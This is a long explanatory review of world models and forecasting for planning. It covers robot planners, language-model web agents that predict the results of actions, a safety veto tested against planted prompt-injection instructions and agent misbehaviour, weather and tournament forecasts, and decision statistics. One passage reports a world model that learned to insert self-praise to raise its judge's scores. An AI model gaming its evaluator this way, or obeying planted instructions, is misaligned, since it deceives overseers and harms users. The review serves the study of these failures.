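Feng and colleagues also tested the parallel model with replanning after every five actions. In block pushing, 49% of episodes ended at the goal, compared with 29% for the single plan. In the two rooms, 55% did with either method. The two tests may have differed in other settings, but the results fit Alrasheed and colleagues' finding that the value of replanning varies widely with the circumstances.

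### When conditions change

Performance often held up when new conditions were close to the old ones. With expert subgoals, Alrasheed and colleagues' planner succeeded in 99% of episodes on four variants of its training tasks, such as closing a tap after training on opening one. It succeeded in 10% on four tasks with new objects or movements, such as using a hammer. They also tested the ranking of actions on 2,958 recordings of a real robot arm. The plannable range in this test was zero to five recorded steps, but these steps differ in length from the simulated ones, and no model controlled the robot.

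A change that people would hardly notice can ruin a result. Singh first tested planning in a 32-pixel copy of the two rooms that looked almost the same as the original. Once encoded, images of the copy were 25 times further from the training data than training images were from one another, and for three training runs the planner did worse than random moves. A standard check of whether the encoder could locate the dot gave nearly perfect results throughout, because it used the original images.

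A result from one checkpoint may also fail to hold for another checkpoint of the same model. Singh specified one experiment in advance, with 110 pairs of goals matched for distance. The early checkpoint reached 79% of goals in the same room and 40% of goals in the other room, a difference far too large to be explained by chance. The corrected checkpoint reached 15% and 21%, respectively, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

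Safety depends on more than the model and planner. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, give the example of a robot that loses track of a hidden obstacle, predicts a clear path, and then cannot stop in time because its controls respond late. Testing the predictor alone would not reveal the delay. Of the experiments above, only the Franka arm trials used a planner to control a physical robot, and success was measured by completed tasks rather than accidents.

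## Experiments with language-model agents that predict before acting

An agent built on a language model can browse the web, run commands and send email, and one mistaken click may place an order or delete a file. The agent can also use a language model as its world model. The model takes the current page and a proposed action and describes in words what would happen next. Language models can often do this without special training because they have learned a good deal about websites and software from text.

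### From a proposed click to a forecast

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced WebDreamer, an early agent that predicts before acting. To find a disk drive in an online shop, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4o proposes several actions on the current page, such as clicking "Electronics", clicking "Office Products" or typing "Disk" into the search box, and drops any that seem irrelevant. GPT-4o or a smaller trained model then describes how each remaining action would change the page. GPT-4o rates each predicted result several times as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and WebDreamer averages the ratings. It carries out the action with the highest average, observes the real page and repeats the process, as in model predictive control.

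| Test | Acting directly | WebDreamer with GPT-4o | Searching with real actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena (233 tasks on copies of websites) | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks on live websites) | 26% | 37% | — |
| Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks on live websites) | 20.2% | 25.0% | — |

Searching with real actions means trying a path and resetting the website if it fails. This worked best on the copies, but an agent can't reset a real shop's website after placing an order. It also took 12 to 16 minutes per task, versus three to four for WebDreamer and under a minute and a half for acting directly. The gain on Mind2Web-Live was only five tasks.

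The forecasts seem to account for most of the improvement. When GPT-4o rated actions without first predicting their results, it did only slightly better than acting directly. But the forecasts have to be good. On two of the three tests, WebDreamer did slightly worse than acting directly when its predictor was Qwen2-VL-7B, a small general-purpose model. Looking two or three steps ahead helped less than looking one step ahead.

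WebDreamer uses forecasts to rank actions, but forecasts can also be used to veto them. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, distinguishes simulators, which help an agent choose among candidates, from verifiers, which screen or rewrite an action the agent has already proposed. A veto needs only one candidate, but the agent then has to find a better action.

### Does forecasting improve the choice?

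*Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of forecast using the same agent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The world model was Qwen3.5-27B, trained on records of earlier attempts at similar tasks. Claude proposed an action, read the forecast, then kept or changed the action. The tests were 271 text-based science tasks from ScienceWorld and 165 WebArena-Lite tasks on copies of websites.

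| What Claude received | ScienceWorld success | WebArena-Lite success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.6% | 72.7% |
| Forecast of the next observation | 58.5% | 73.1% |
| Forecast up to the next subgoal | 67.6% | 74.3% |
| Forecast of the whole remaining task | 65.6% | 71.1% |
| A similar task, already solved | 70.2% | 73.3% |
| Warnings of likely failures | 71.4% | 75.0% |
| Warnings, after reinforcement learning | 78.9% | 80.4% |

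Forecasting only the next observation helped little, probably because an agent can seldom tell from one page whether a plan will work. Forecasting the whole remaining task lowered success on the websites. Among ordinary forecasts, those that stopped at the next subgoal worked best. Nearby subgoals also helped most in the robot-arm experiments.

Wang and colleagues then examined which forecasts led Claude to change its action. Of 400 forecasts that led to a change, 77% warned of a failure, compared with 29% of 400 that did not. They therefore trained a world model that issues a warning only when it predicts a failure. A language model produced the training examples by comparing failed and successful attempts at the same task. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward warnings that helped Claude succeed.

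Not all of the gain comes from prediction. On ScienceWorld, showing Claude a similar solved task helped more than any of the ordinary forecasts. Claude seems to have lacked knowledge of how this environment works, and a forecast is only one way to supply it. On WebArena-Lite, reinforcement learning was used only for the warnings, because of its cost. Before that step, the warnings beat the subgoal forecasts by 0.7 percentage points, well within the variation between runs.

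An agent can have accurate forecasts and still not benefit from them if it uses them badly. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine models an exact copy of their environment to try moves in. Average success across four kinds of task fell for six of the models (from 40% to 36% for GPT-4o, for example), stayed the same for one, and rose by one or two percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Requiring the models to use the copy made the average results even worse. Many agents kept replanning without making progress. Each trial move also used up one of the agent's limited turns, which may explain part of the decline.

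An agent may not need a description of the result. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives an example with a world model too simple to represent everything. The version that best fits the whole result picks the worse of two candidates every time, even with a perfect judge, while a version fitted only to the reward picks the better one. WebDreamer's direct ratings did worse than its forecasts, but they came from a general-purpose model not trained to predict rewards.

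### How accurately models predict the next state

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could predict the exact next response of several text environments. Given three examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 77% of the time in a simulated household, 73% in ScienceWorld and 57% in a web shop. GPT-5 scored 67%, 49% and 66%, in the same order. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, reached 99.9%, 98.6% and 79% after training on tens of thousands of recorded episodes.

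Li and colleagues had agents work entirely inside the trained model, then replayed their actions in the real environment. In the web shop, the replayed actions succeeded about two-thirds as often as those of agents that had worked in the real shop from the start. In the household, they succeeded 96% as often. The plans were much more reliable than they would have been if errors were independent, in which case a model that is right 79% of the time would get ten steps in a row right only about 10% of the time. Many of the errors in the shop presumably concerned details that did not affect which item to buy.

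*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) tested how well newer models predict the responses of real terminals, coding tools, search engines, websites, phones and desktops. A judge model compared 2,170 predictions per model with the real responses and scored them for accuracy, consistency and other qualities. The average scores out of 100 were 58 for GPT-5.4, 57 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 55 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These scores measure the quality of the predictions, not the percentage that were right. Factual accuracy was the weakest area. No model scored above 38 on search results, which depend on web pages that keep changing.

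In *Grid-Bench*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how accuracy falls as the number of steps increases. They gave six models a grid of about 250 cells, exact rules and a list of events, such as moving an object until it hits an obstacle. The models had to give the final value of every cell without tools.

| Model | Whole grid right after 1 event | Whole grid right after 16 events |
|---|---|---|
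| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 45% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 78% | 6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 77% | 9% |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 71% | 32% |
| GLM-5 | 50% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 36% | 3% |

After 64 events, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 13% of the time. If it had an independent 5% chance of error at each event, it would be right 44% of the time after 16 events and 4% after 64, so small errors at a steady rate could explain most of its decline. Its wrong answers still contained useful information. After 64 events, its grids matched the correct one in 82% of cells on average, whereas copying the starting grid would have matched 51%.

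OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may do better. An agent that can write and run code could also avoid such mistakes by using a short program to apply these rules. Real websites are harder to predict this way because they don't publish their rules.

Most tests of predicted screens still cover only one step, according to *GUI-CC* (2026). This benchmark feeds predicted screens back to the model and checks whether an agent makes progress or gets stuck. A model with high average accuracy can also predict poorly in the cases where accuracy matters most for a veto. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model that predicts a program's output before the program runs. The model's training data include failed runs because models trained only on successful runs are least accurate on faulty programs.

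### SafePred

In *SAFEPRED*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) built a veto for actions whose harm may appear only later. In their example, an agent gets one project running by changing a computer's main version of the programming language Python, but this breaks other software that depends on the old version.

Before each action, SafePred gives a language model the current screen in text form, the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, recent steps, the task and a list of safety rules. The model predicts what will change on the screen in the short term and whether, in the long term, the action will advance the task, create obstacles or do something irreversible. It judges the long-term effects directly, without a step-by-step rollout, because Chen and colleagues consider long rollouts unreliable. The model then lists any rules the action would break. If the risk score is above 0.7, SafePred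 blocks the action, explains why and has the agent revise its plan. In one case, SafePred predicted that the agent would type the word "password" when asked for an administrator's password. It blocked the action, and the agent waited for the user instead.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o proposed one action at a time and Qwen3-Max made the predictions. The experiment used 84 web tasks from WASP, in which attackers have planted instructions for the agent, and 100 desktop tasks from two OS-Harm categories, planted instructions and misbehaviour by the agent itself. HarmonyGuard, the strongest competing method, checks actions against rules without predicting their later effects.

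| Safeguard | OS-Harm: obeyed rules | OS-Harm: completed task | WASP: obeyed rules | WASP: completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95% | 16% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| List of safety rules | 92% | 17% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred did best on every measure, but average time per task on OS-Harm rose from 79 to 233 seconds. With a predictor of only 8 billion parameters, trained on the forecasts of larger models, the agent obeyed the rules in 94% of OS-Harm tasks. It completed 23% of the tasks, barely more than it did without a safeguard.

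The evidence on long-term harm is much weaker. It comes from 44 of the OS-Harm tasks, and the agent obeyed the rules in 41 of them without a safeguard. SafePred and the general safety prompt each raised this to 44, but the agent completed only one task with the prompt. Chen and colleagues report that the agent completed 35% of these tasks with SafePred, the same as for all 100 OS-Harm tasks, but no whole number of tasks out of 44 gives that percentage. Their other figures imply that it completed 11 tasks, or 25%, compared with 10 without a safeguard.

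In a separate test on recorded WASP steps, SafePred classified 90.6% of steps correctly and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe ones. If false alarms are independent, a task with 20 safe steps has a 60% chance of at least one false alarm. The safety classifier gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which does not predict consequences, wrongly flagged only 2.5% of safe steps and was nearly as accurate overall, at 89.4%.

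Chen and colleagues do not report how many harmful steps SafePred missed, but their figures imply a minimum. SafePred misclassified 9.4% of all steps. False alarms were at most 4.5% of all steps, so missed harms were at least 4.9%. If a fifth of the steps were harmful, SafePred missed about 29% of them.

### One misunderstanding, three approvals

Suppose an agent is tidying a mailbox, and its language model wrongly assumes that a button marked "Clear" only hides messages, when it permanently deletes them. The model proposes clicking the button, predicts that the messages will be hidden, and rates this result as harmless. Three independent checks that each missed a danger 10% of the time would all miss it once in a thousand cases, but three checks that relied on the same mistaken assumption could all miss it once in ten.

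*Predict the Reward, Not the World* applies the $2e$ rule to agents that predict results and then judge them. For values between 0 and 1, $e$ is the sum of the prediction errors at each step plus the judge's error. With three steps, a prediction error of 0.02 per step and a judging error of 0.05, $e$ is 0.11, so the agent could lose up to 0.22. Independent errors sometimes cancel, but a shared misunderstanding tends to push both errors in the same direction, which brings the loss closer to this worst case.

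Something similar happened in WebDreamer, which used GPT-4o in every role. When GPT-4o predicted two or three steps ahead, it generated convenient actions that the predicted page did not offer. All the paths then looked plausible, so the ratings were worse at separating good actions from bad ones.

Using a separate predictor may not solve the problem, because the agent decides what to ask it. Qian and colleagues let agents answering questions about images request pictures from a video generator, Wan2.1. If an agent's first guess was wrong, its request could lead the generator to produce a convincing picture of that guess. They recommend simulating several rival guesses and comparing each with what the agent observes.

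A separate judge can fail too. The Qwen Team used a language model to score its world model's predictions during training, and the world model learned to insert praise for its own output. This raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate, so the team checked some predictions with ordinary programs, which praise cannot influence.

SafePred uses different models to propose and to check actions, but Qwen3-Max both makes the predictions and judges them in a single response. It also reads the agent's reasoning first, so any misunderstanding in that reasoning could influence the check.

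None of these studies tested the shared-error problem directly. A direct test would count the harmful actions that passed every check when one model filled all three roles and when different models of similar accuracy filled them. Gu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the predictor with Dreamer-7B, a small model they had trained on web interactions, and success on Online-Mind2Web fell from 37% to 35%. But Dreamer-7B also differs from GPT-4o in size and training, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of having a predictor that makes different mistakes.

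New information may help more than a second opinion. The warnings that improved Claude's results came from a model trained on failures in the same environment. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) reviews R-WoM, a system whose predictor looks up information instead of relying only on what it learned in training. In the mailbox example, a help page explaining the "Clear" button could correct the mistake at all three stages.

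### From test websites to real accounts

Test websites let researchers isolate the effect of forecasts, as simulators do for robots, and reset the site after each run. A real account has a history that the current page may not show. For example, a shared folder may contain the only copy of a colleague's work, and a model that sees only the folder's name cannot predict what deleting it would destroy.

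WebDreamer's tests on live websites were less artificial, but they measured completed tasks rather than unwanted purchases or lost data. The automatic scoring on Online-Mind2Web agreed with human judgement only 85% of the time.

The SafePred tests measured harm indirectly, by having a language model judge whether the agent had obeyed the rules. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the predicted long-term damage would have occurred, and they acknowledge that existing benchmarks rarely represent delayed or cumulative harm. They also took SafePred's safety rules from the papers that introduced the two benchmarks, so the rules suited the dangers in the tests. A user's own rules may not cover the dangers the agent encounters.

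The number of tasks also limits the conclusions. Even if the 44 long-term tasks were a random sample of real use, an agent that obeyed the rules in all of them could still break them in up to 6.6% of cases, at a 95% confidence level. At ten tasks a day, that could mean several violations a week.

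## Records of forecasts compared with what happened

Weather services and forecasting tournaments record their predictions before the event, so anyone can check them later. These records are better evidence of real-world accuracy than tests on tasks researchers designed. But most of the recorded forecasts are about what will happen, and a planner needs to know what each alternative would cause.

### How to score a forecast

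If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, that doesn't prove the forecast wrong. Judging a forecaster takes many forecasts and a way to combine them. The most common measure, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability of event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

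Suppose it rains on 60 days out of 200. One forecaster says 30% every day and scores

$$0.3 \times 0.49 + 0.7 \times 0.09 = 0.21.$$

Another says 90% on 50 days, of which 45 turn out wet, and 10% on the other 150, of which 15 turn out wet. Her score is

$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.81 = 0.09.$$

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, because it rained as often as they said it would. The second is far more useful, since her forecasts separate the wet days from the dry ones. It still did not rain on 5 of the 50 days when she said 90%. Better calibration could not have prevented this, because 90% would have been too low if it had rained on all 50 days. An agent that treats each of her 90% forecasts as certain will be wrong one time in ten, and a plan that needs ten such events to happen has only a 35% chance of working if they are independent.

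A good Brier score also does not guarantee good decisions. If the true probability is $q$, a forecast of $p$ has an expected score of $q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$, so the forecaster's error adds $(p-q)^2$. The warehouse robot has a 10% chance of slipping on the ramp and should take the lift whenever that chance is above 8%. A forecast of 5% adds only 0.0025 to the expected score but leads the robot to take the ramp. A forecast of 20% adds 0.01, four times as much, but the robot still takes the lift. The score also barely penalizes ruling out a rare accident, since a forecast of zero for a one-in-a-thousand chance adds only a millionth to the expected score.

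### Weather forecasts by lead time

Meteorologists often measure forecast skill by the anomaly correlation, which compares the predicted departures from normal conditions with the actual ones. A perfect forecast scores 1, and forecasters usually consider a forecast useful only if it scores at least 0.6. For large-scale pressure patterns in the northern hemisphere, the best physics-based forecasts fall to about 0.8 after a week and about 0.6 after ten days. Peter Bauer and colleagues estimated in 2015 that forecasts had been gaining about a day of useful range per decade. CBS News' *MIT researchers use AI to improve weather forecasts up to 6 weeks* similarly reports that everyday forecasts are often useful seven to ten days ahead but much less accurate beyond two weeks.

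AI models that learn from past weather have overtaken physics-based models on most measures. *GraphCast* (2022) describes a Google DeepMind model that produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute and beat the best single physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 comparisons. Its successors also compete with ensembles, which are sets of forecasts from slightly different starting states. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) describes the gap between AI models and the leading physics-based ensemble, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), as generally quite large. ECMWF now also runs an AI ensemble, and in May 2026 it announced upgrades to both its physics-based and AI systems.

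Forecasters can estimate a probability from how much the forecasts in an ensemble disagree. If 40 of 50 forecasts predict rain in a town, the raw estimate is 80%, and forecasters can check whether it rains on about 80% of such days. The average of an ensemble is usually more accurate than any one of its forecasts, because averaging partly cancels the features they disagree about. But if all the forecasts share a flaw in the model, the probabilities can be wrong even when the forecasts agree.

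Record-breaking weather is a hard test for models trained on past weather. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that GraphCast and similar AI models, which each produced a single forecast, did worse than a physics-based model on record heat, cold and wind, although they did better on average. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports the opposite result for AI models that produce ensembles of forecasts, so not all AI models had this weakness.

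According to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Google DeepMind's hurricane model is as accurate three days ahead as earlier models were two days ahead, which gives people an extra day to prepare. It can generate 1,000 scenarios for each storm. Specialists at the US National Hurricane Center still compare and blend several models, because a single model can change its predicted track drastically from one run to the next.

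Forecasts for two to six weeks ahead have a more limited aim, such as predicting whether a given week will be warmer or wetter than normal. In an international competition, a team at MIT used AI to correct the errors of existing models, and its forecasts improved on historical averages by twice as much as a leading model's did. Judah Cohen, who led the work, told CBS News that the accuracy was still modest. Snell (2026) reports in *AIFS-SUBS* that ECMWF has also begun experimental AI forecasts for this range.

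### How far a forecast can reach in hindsight

Part of a forecast's error comes from the model and part from imperfect knowledge of the present weather. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, tested how far ahead GraphCast could predict the weather if its starting conditions were as favourable as possible. They ran forecasts from 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020, and compared each with the weather that followed. They then worked out which small changes to the starting conditions would have reduced the error, made those changes and repeated the process.

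Adjustments fitted to two weeks of later weather reduced the squared error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim fitted the adjustments to 32 days of weather. The anomaly correlation for pressure patterns then stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days, and some skill was still statistically detectable at 33 days. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the present weather.

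The method uses the very weather it is supposed to predict, so this was not forecasting in the ordinary sense. Nobody yet has a way to find the right adjustments in advance. In GraphCast, small differences between starting states double about once a day, so over twenty days they can grow roughly a million times. This sensitivity ruins a forecast made without knowing the outcome, though it lets someone who does know the outcome steer the forecast with tiny adjustments. For forecasts beyond two weeks, the adjustments had to be so fine that Vonich and Hakim switched to higher-precision arithmetic.

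The adjustments probably compensated for flaws in GraphCast as well as errors in the starting conditions. When Vonich and Hakim used them in a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, the average improvement peaked at 21% on day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day, and some forecasts got worse. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, but that explains only some of the difference.

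A follow-up supports this suspicion. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted GraphCast itself instead of the starting conditions, and the forecasts improved by about as much. A good fit in hindsight therefore does not show whether the model or the starting conditions were wrong. When Vonich and Hakim accepted changes to the starting conditions only if they helped both models, the gap between the models' average improvements shrank from 64% to 10%.

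Vonich and Hakim argue that the large-scale atmosphere may be predictable for much longer than the two weeks suggested by Lorenz's work on chaos. They may be right, but the argument for a two-week limit relies on very small errors growing rapidly, which doesn't happen in GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim suggest that such errors may matter less in the real atmosphere than meteorologists have assumed. Forecasts made in advance from better measurements would be much stronger evidence.

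### World events

The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments on questions about politics, economics and other events. On September 5, 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in its seasonal Metaculus Cup, which no AI had won before. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that Jeffrey Liang, a Texan working alone, built the winning bot in less than 150 hours. The questions covered no more than about four months, and the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. Points also depended on how long a forecast stayed close to the truth, which may favour bots because they can keep updating their forecasts without fatigue.

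A separate Metaculus series compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the following scores, where zero would mean the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bots' score per question against the professionals | Statistically significant lead for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
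| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer result was a statistical tie. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 93% of the time. Human professionals took the top four individual places. Adding more bots did not help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

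ForecastBench, another continuing test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. As of October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 0.101, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. A calibrated forecaster who was always 91% sure would score about 0.081, and one who was always 89% sure about 0.101. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* rated several AI systems as equal to the superforecasters. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*, arguing partly that an AI that follows prediction markets will overreact to news whenever the market does.

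Many ForecastBench questions come with a market price, which is already a good forecast. *The copier line* compared 527 forecasters with the prices they had been shown and found that 442 did worse than the price and none demonstrably beat it. An agent deciding whether to delete a folder has no market price to consult, so a good record on these questions may not carry over to such decisions.

A forecast can be more accurate than the consensus and still give the actual outcome less than a 50% chance. In CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026), the company's chief executive cites Colombia's presidential election, which Abelardo De La Espriella won. Early in the summer Metaculus Cup, Mantic's system gave him about a 40% chance of winning, compared with a consensus of roughly 30%. Mantic's forecast had the better Brier score (0.36 against 0.49), but anyone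 who prepared for the more likely result under either forecast would have prepared for his defeat.

### What will happen and what an action would cause

A forecaster can have an excellent record and still give a planner the wrong numbers. Suppose a foreman inspects the ramp before each trip and sends the robot down only when the ramp looks dry. He misses some wet patches, so the ramp is wet on 4% of these trips and the robot slips on 2% of them. A model trained on the records predicts a 2% chance of slipping, and that forecast is perfectly calibrated as long as the foreman keeps inspecting.

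Now a planner replaces the foreman. At a 2% risk the ramp appears to be worth 9, compared with 6 for the lift, so the planner sends the robot down the ramp every day. But the ramp is wet on 20% of all days, so the robot slips on 10% of trips and the ramp is worth only 5. The old forecasts were accurate for the trips when the foreman chose the ramp, but not for using it regardless of the weather. Checking them against the old trips could not have exposed the difference.

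Weather forecasters mostly avoid this problem because their forecasts don't change the weather, and most tournament questions concern events forecasters cannot influence. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) suggests that the real challenge may now be working out how to use forecasts rather than how to make them accurate. One remedy for the problem is to choose actions at random, as in the decision markets described earlier. If the ramp were chosen on random days, the slips on those days would show the effect of choosing it. Such tests can be costly, but researchers have already run many randomised experiments on people, and some have asked forecasters to predict the results.

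### Predicting the results of experiments

Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2021) tested 54 four-week programmes to encourage exercise on more than 61,000 members of an American gym chain. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased gym visits, by 9% to 27%. The most successful one gave people a small bonus for returning after a missed workout. The researchers also asked members of the public, professors of public health and specialists in applied behavioural science to predict the effects. No group's predictions correlated reliably with the results, and on average the forecasters overestimated the benefits about ninefold.

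Chance may explain part of the poor correlation. Each programme had only about a thousand participants on average, so programmes with similar effects could have ended up in the wrong order. But experts and lay people also failed to predict the winner of a larger experiment. In 2022, Milkman and colleagues reported a test of 22 text-message reminders about flu vaccination on nearly 690,000 pharmacy customers, and the most effective one told people that a vaccine was waiting for them.

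Forecasters did much better in a study by Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope (2018). About 10,000 online workers pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes under different incentives, such as higher pay, a donation to charity or a comparison with other workers. The researchers gave 208 academic experts the results for three of these conditions and asked them to predict the other fifteen. The experts' average forecast correlated with the results at 0.77 and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Experts with more citations or higher academic rank did no better, and people without expertise ranked the conditions about as well as the experts.

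Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the contrast. Some of the incentives had very different effects, and the experts could judge from the three known results how hard people typically worked. The gym programmes were more alike, and their effects depended on what people did over several weeks of ordinary life. As with the $2e$ rule, forecasts with the same errors can distinguish options with very different outcomes but not options with similar ones.

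Language models can also make such predictions. Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments with 476 measured effects. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85. It was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which could not have been in the model's training data, so memory is an unlikely explanation. Human forecasters did no better. However, GPT-4 tended to predict effects that were too large, and it was much less accurate on megastudies like the gym experiment, which test many treatments on the same outcome. A planner's choice is more like a megastudy. A model can correctly predict that one survey topic will produce bigger effects than another without being able to predict which of two messages on the same topic will work better.

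Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025) tested that kind of choice with pairs of ideas for AI research, where the task was to predict which idea would do better on a set of benchmarks. A version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on past results and allowed to look up papers was right 77% of the time. On a subset about language processing, it was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for human experts, which is about chance. OpenAI's o3, without the extra training, also did no better than chance. Newer models may need less help, but even at 77%, an agent that relied on the forecasts would pick the worse idea almost a quarter of the time.

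### When a simple rule does as well

If forecasts of each option are poor, an agent may do better to ignore them. The best-known evidence comes from investment. Standard portfolio theory, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952, treats the choice as an optimisation problem. Given the expected returns $\mu$ above a safe investment and the matrix $\Sigma$ of their variances and covariances, the best weights are proportional to

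$$\Sigma^{-1}\mu.$$

Nobody knows $\mu$ or $\Sigma$, so investors estimate them from past prices. Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal (2009) compared 14 versions of this method with dividing the money equally among the $N$ available assets. None of the 14 was consistently better than equal division across seven datasets.

A small example shows how the optimisation goes wrong. Suppose two funds each have an expected return of 5% a year above a safe investment and a standard deviation of 20%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.9. The best portfolio is half of each. Ten years of data would give each average return a standard error of about 6 percentage points, but suppose the investor is lucky and the estimates are off by only one point, at 6% and 4%. With equal variances, the weights are proportional to

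$$6 - 0.9 \times 4 = 2.4 \quad\text{and}\quad 4 - 0.9 \times 6 = -1.4.$$

For every $100 of their own, the investor therefore borrows $140 worth of the second fund, sells it and puts $240 into the first. The true expected return is still 5%, but the standard deviation rises from about 19.5% to 26%. As with the optimizer's curse, the optimisation selected this portfolio because an error made it look better than it was.

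DeMiguel and colleagues saw the same effect in real data. They measured performance with the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above that of a safe investment by its standard deviation. For a set of American industry sectors, the optimised portfolio had a monthly ratio of 0.38 when they chose the weights with hindsight, but only 0.08 when they estimated the weights from earlier data. Equal division gave 0.19. They calculated that the basic method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal division with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months, or 500 years, with 50.

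The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer uses this result to argue that simple rules can beat complex calculation in an uncertain world. With Henry Brighton, he explained such cases in 2009 by splitting a prediction's expected squared error into three parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}.$$

Equal division is biased, because equal weights are seldom the best ones. But it requires no estimates, so its weights have no variance, whereas a full optimisation with 50 assets requires estimates of 50 average returns, 50 variances and 1,225 covariances. Gigerenzer often points out that Markowitz himself split his retirement savings equally between stocks and bonds.

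Several economists blame this result more on bad estimates than on optimisation. Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington (2010) objected that DeMiguel and colleagues had estimated expected returns from only five or ten years of data. When they used longer records, or even crude but plausible assumptions about returns, optimised portfolios usually beat equal division. Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek (2012) argued that the design of the original comparison had pushed the optimised portfolios towards extreme positions, and they found simple strategies that used some estimates and did better than equal division. Jun Tu and Guofu Zhou (2011) combined equal division with optimised weights, and the combination usually did better than either one alone. This resembles the Bayesian remedy for the optimizer's curse, with equal division as the starting point.

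These replies weaken the case for ignoring forecasts altogether, but they all work by restraining the estimates in some way, so Gigerenzer's practical point still holds. Equal division also depends on a sensible list of options. Given two index funds and a lottery ticket, it would put a third of an investor's money into lottery tickets. It works partly because an investor can hold a little of everything, so one bad choice loses only a fraction of the total. The warehouse robot cannot spread its risk this way, because it must send the whole crate by either the ramp or the lift.

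## What deployed systems show

Systems in daily use operate in situations that no researcher chose, so their records are good evidence of how often they fail under ordinary conditions. These records are much weaker evidence about harms too rare to have happened yet, or about conditions that have changed since the records were made.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a system has completed $n$ independent trials without a failure, and each trial had the same unknown chance $p$ of failing. The probability of such a record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

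$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A warehouse robot that has made 1,000 trips without breaking a crate could still break one on up to 0.3% of trips. If its true breakage rate were higher, it would have less than a 5% chance of completing 1,000 trips without breaking one.

For rare harms, $n$ has to be very large. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated it for US road deaths, which then occurred at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

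Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports in its published safety data that its driverless cars had no crashes involving a serious injury or death in three cities through June 2026. The table applies the rule to each city.

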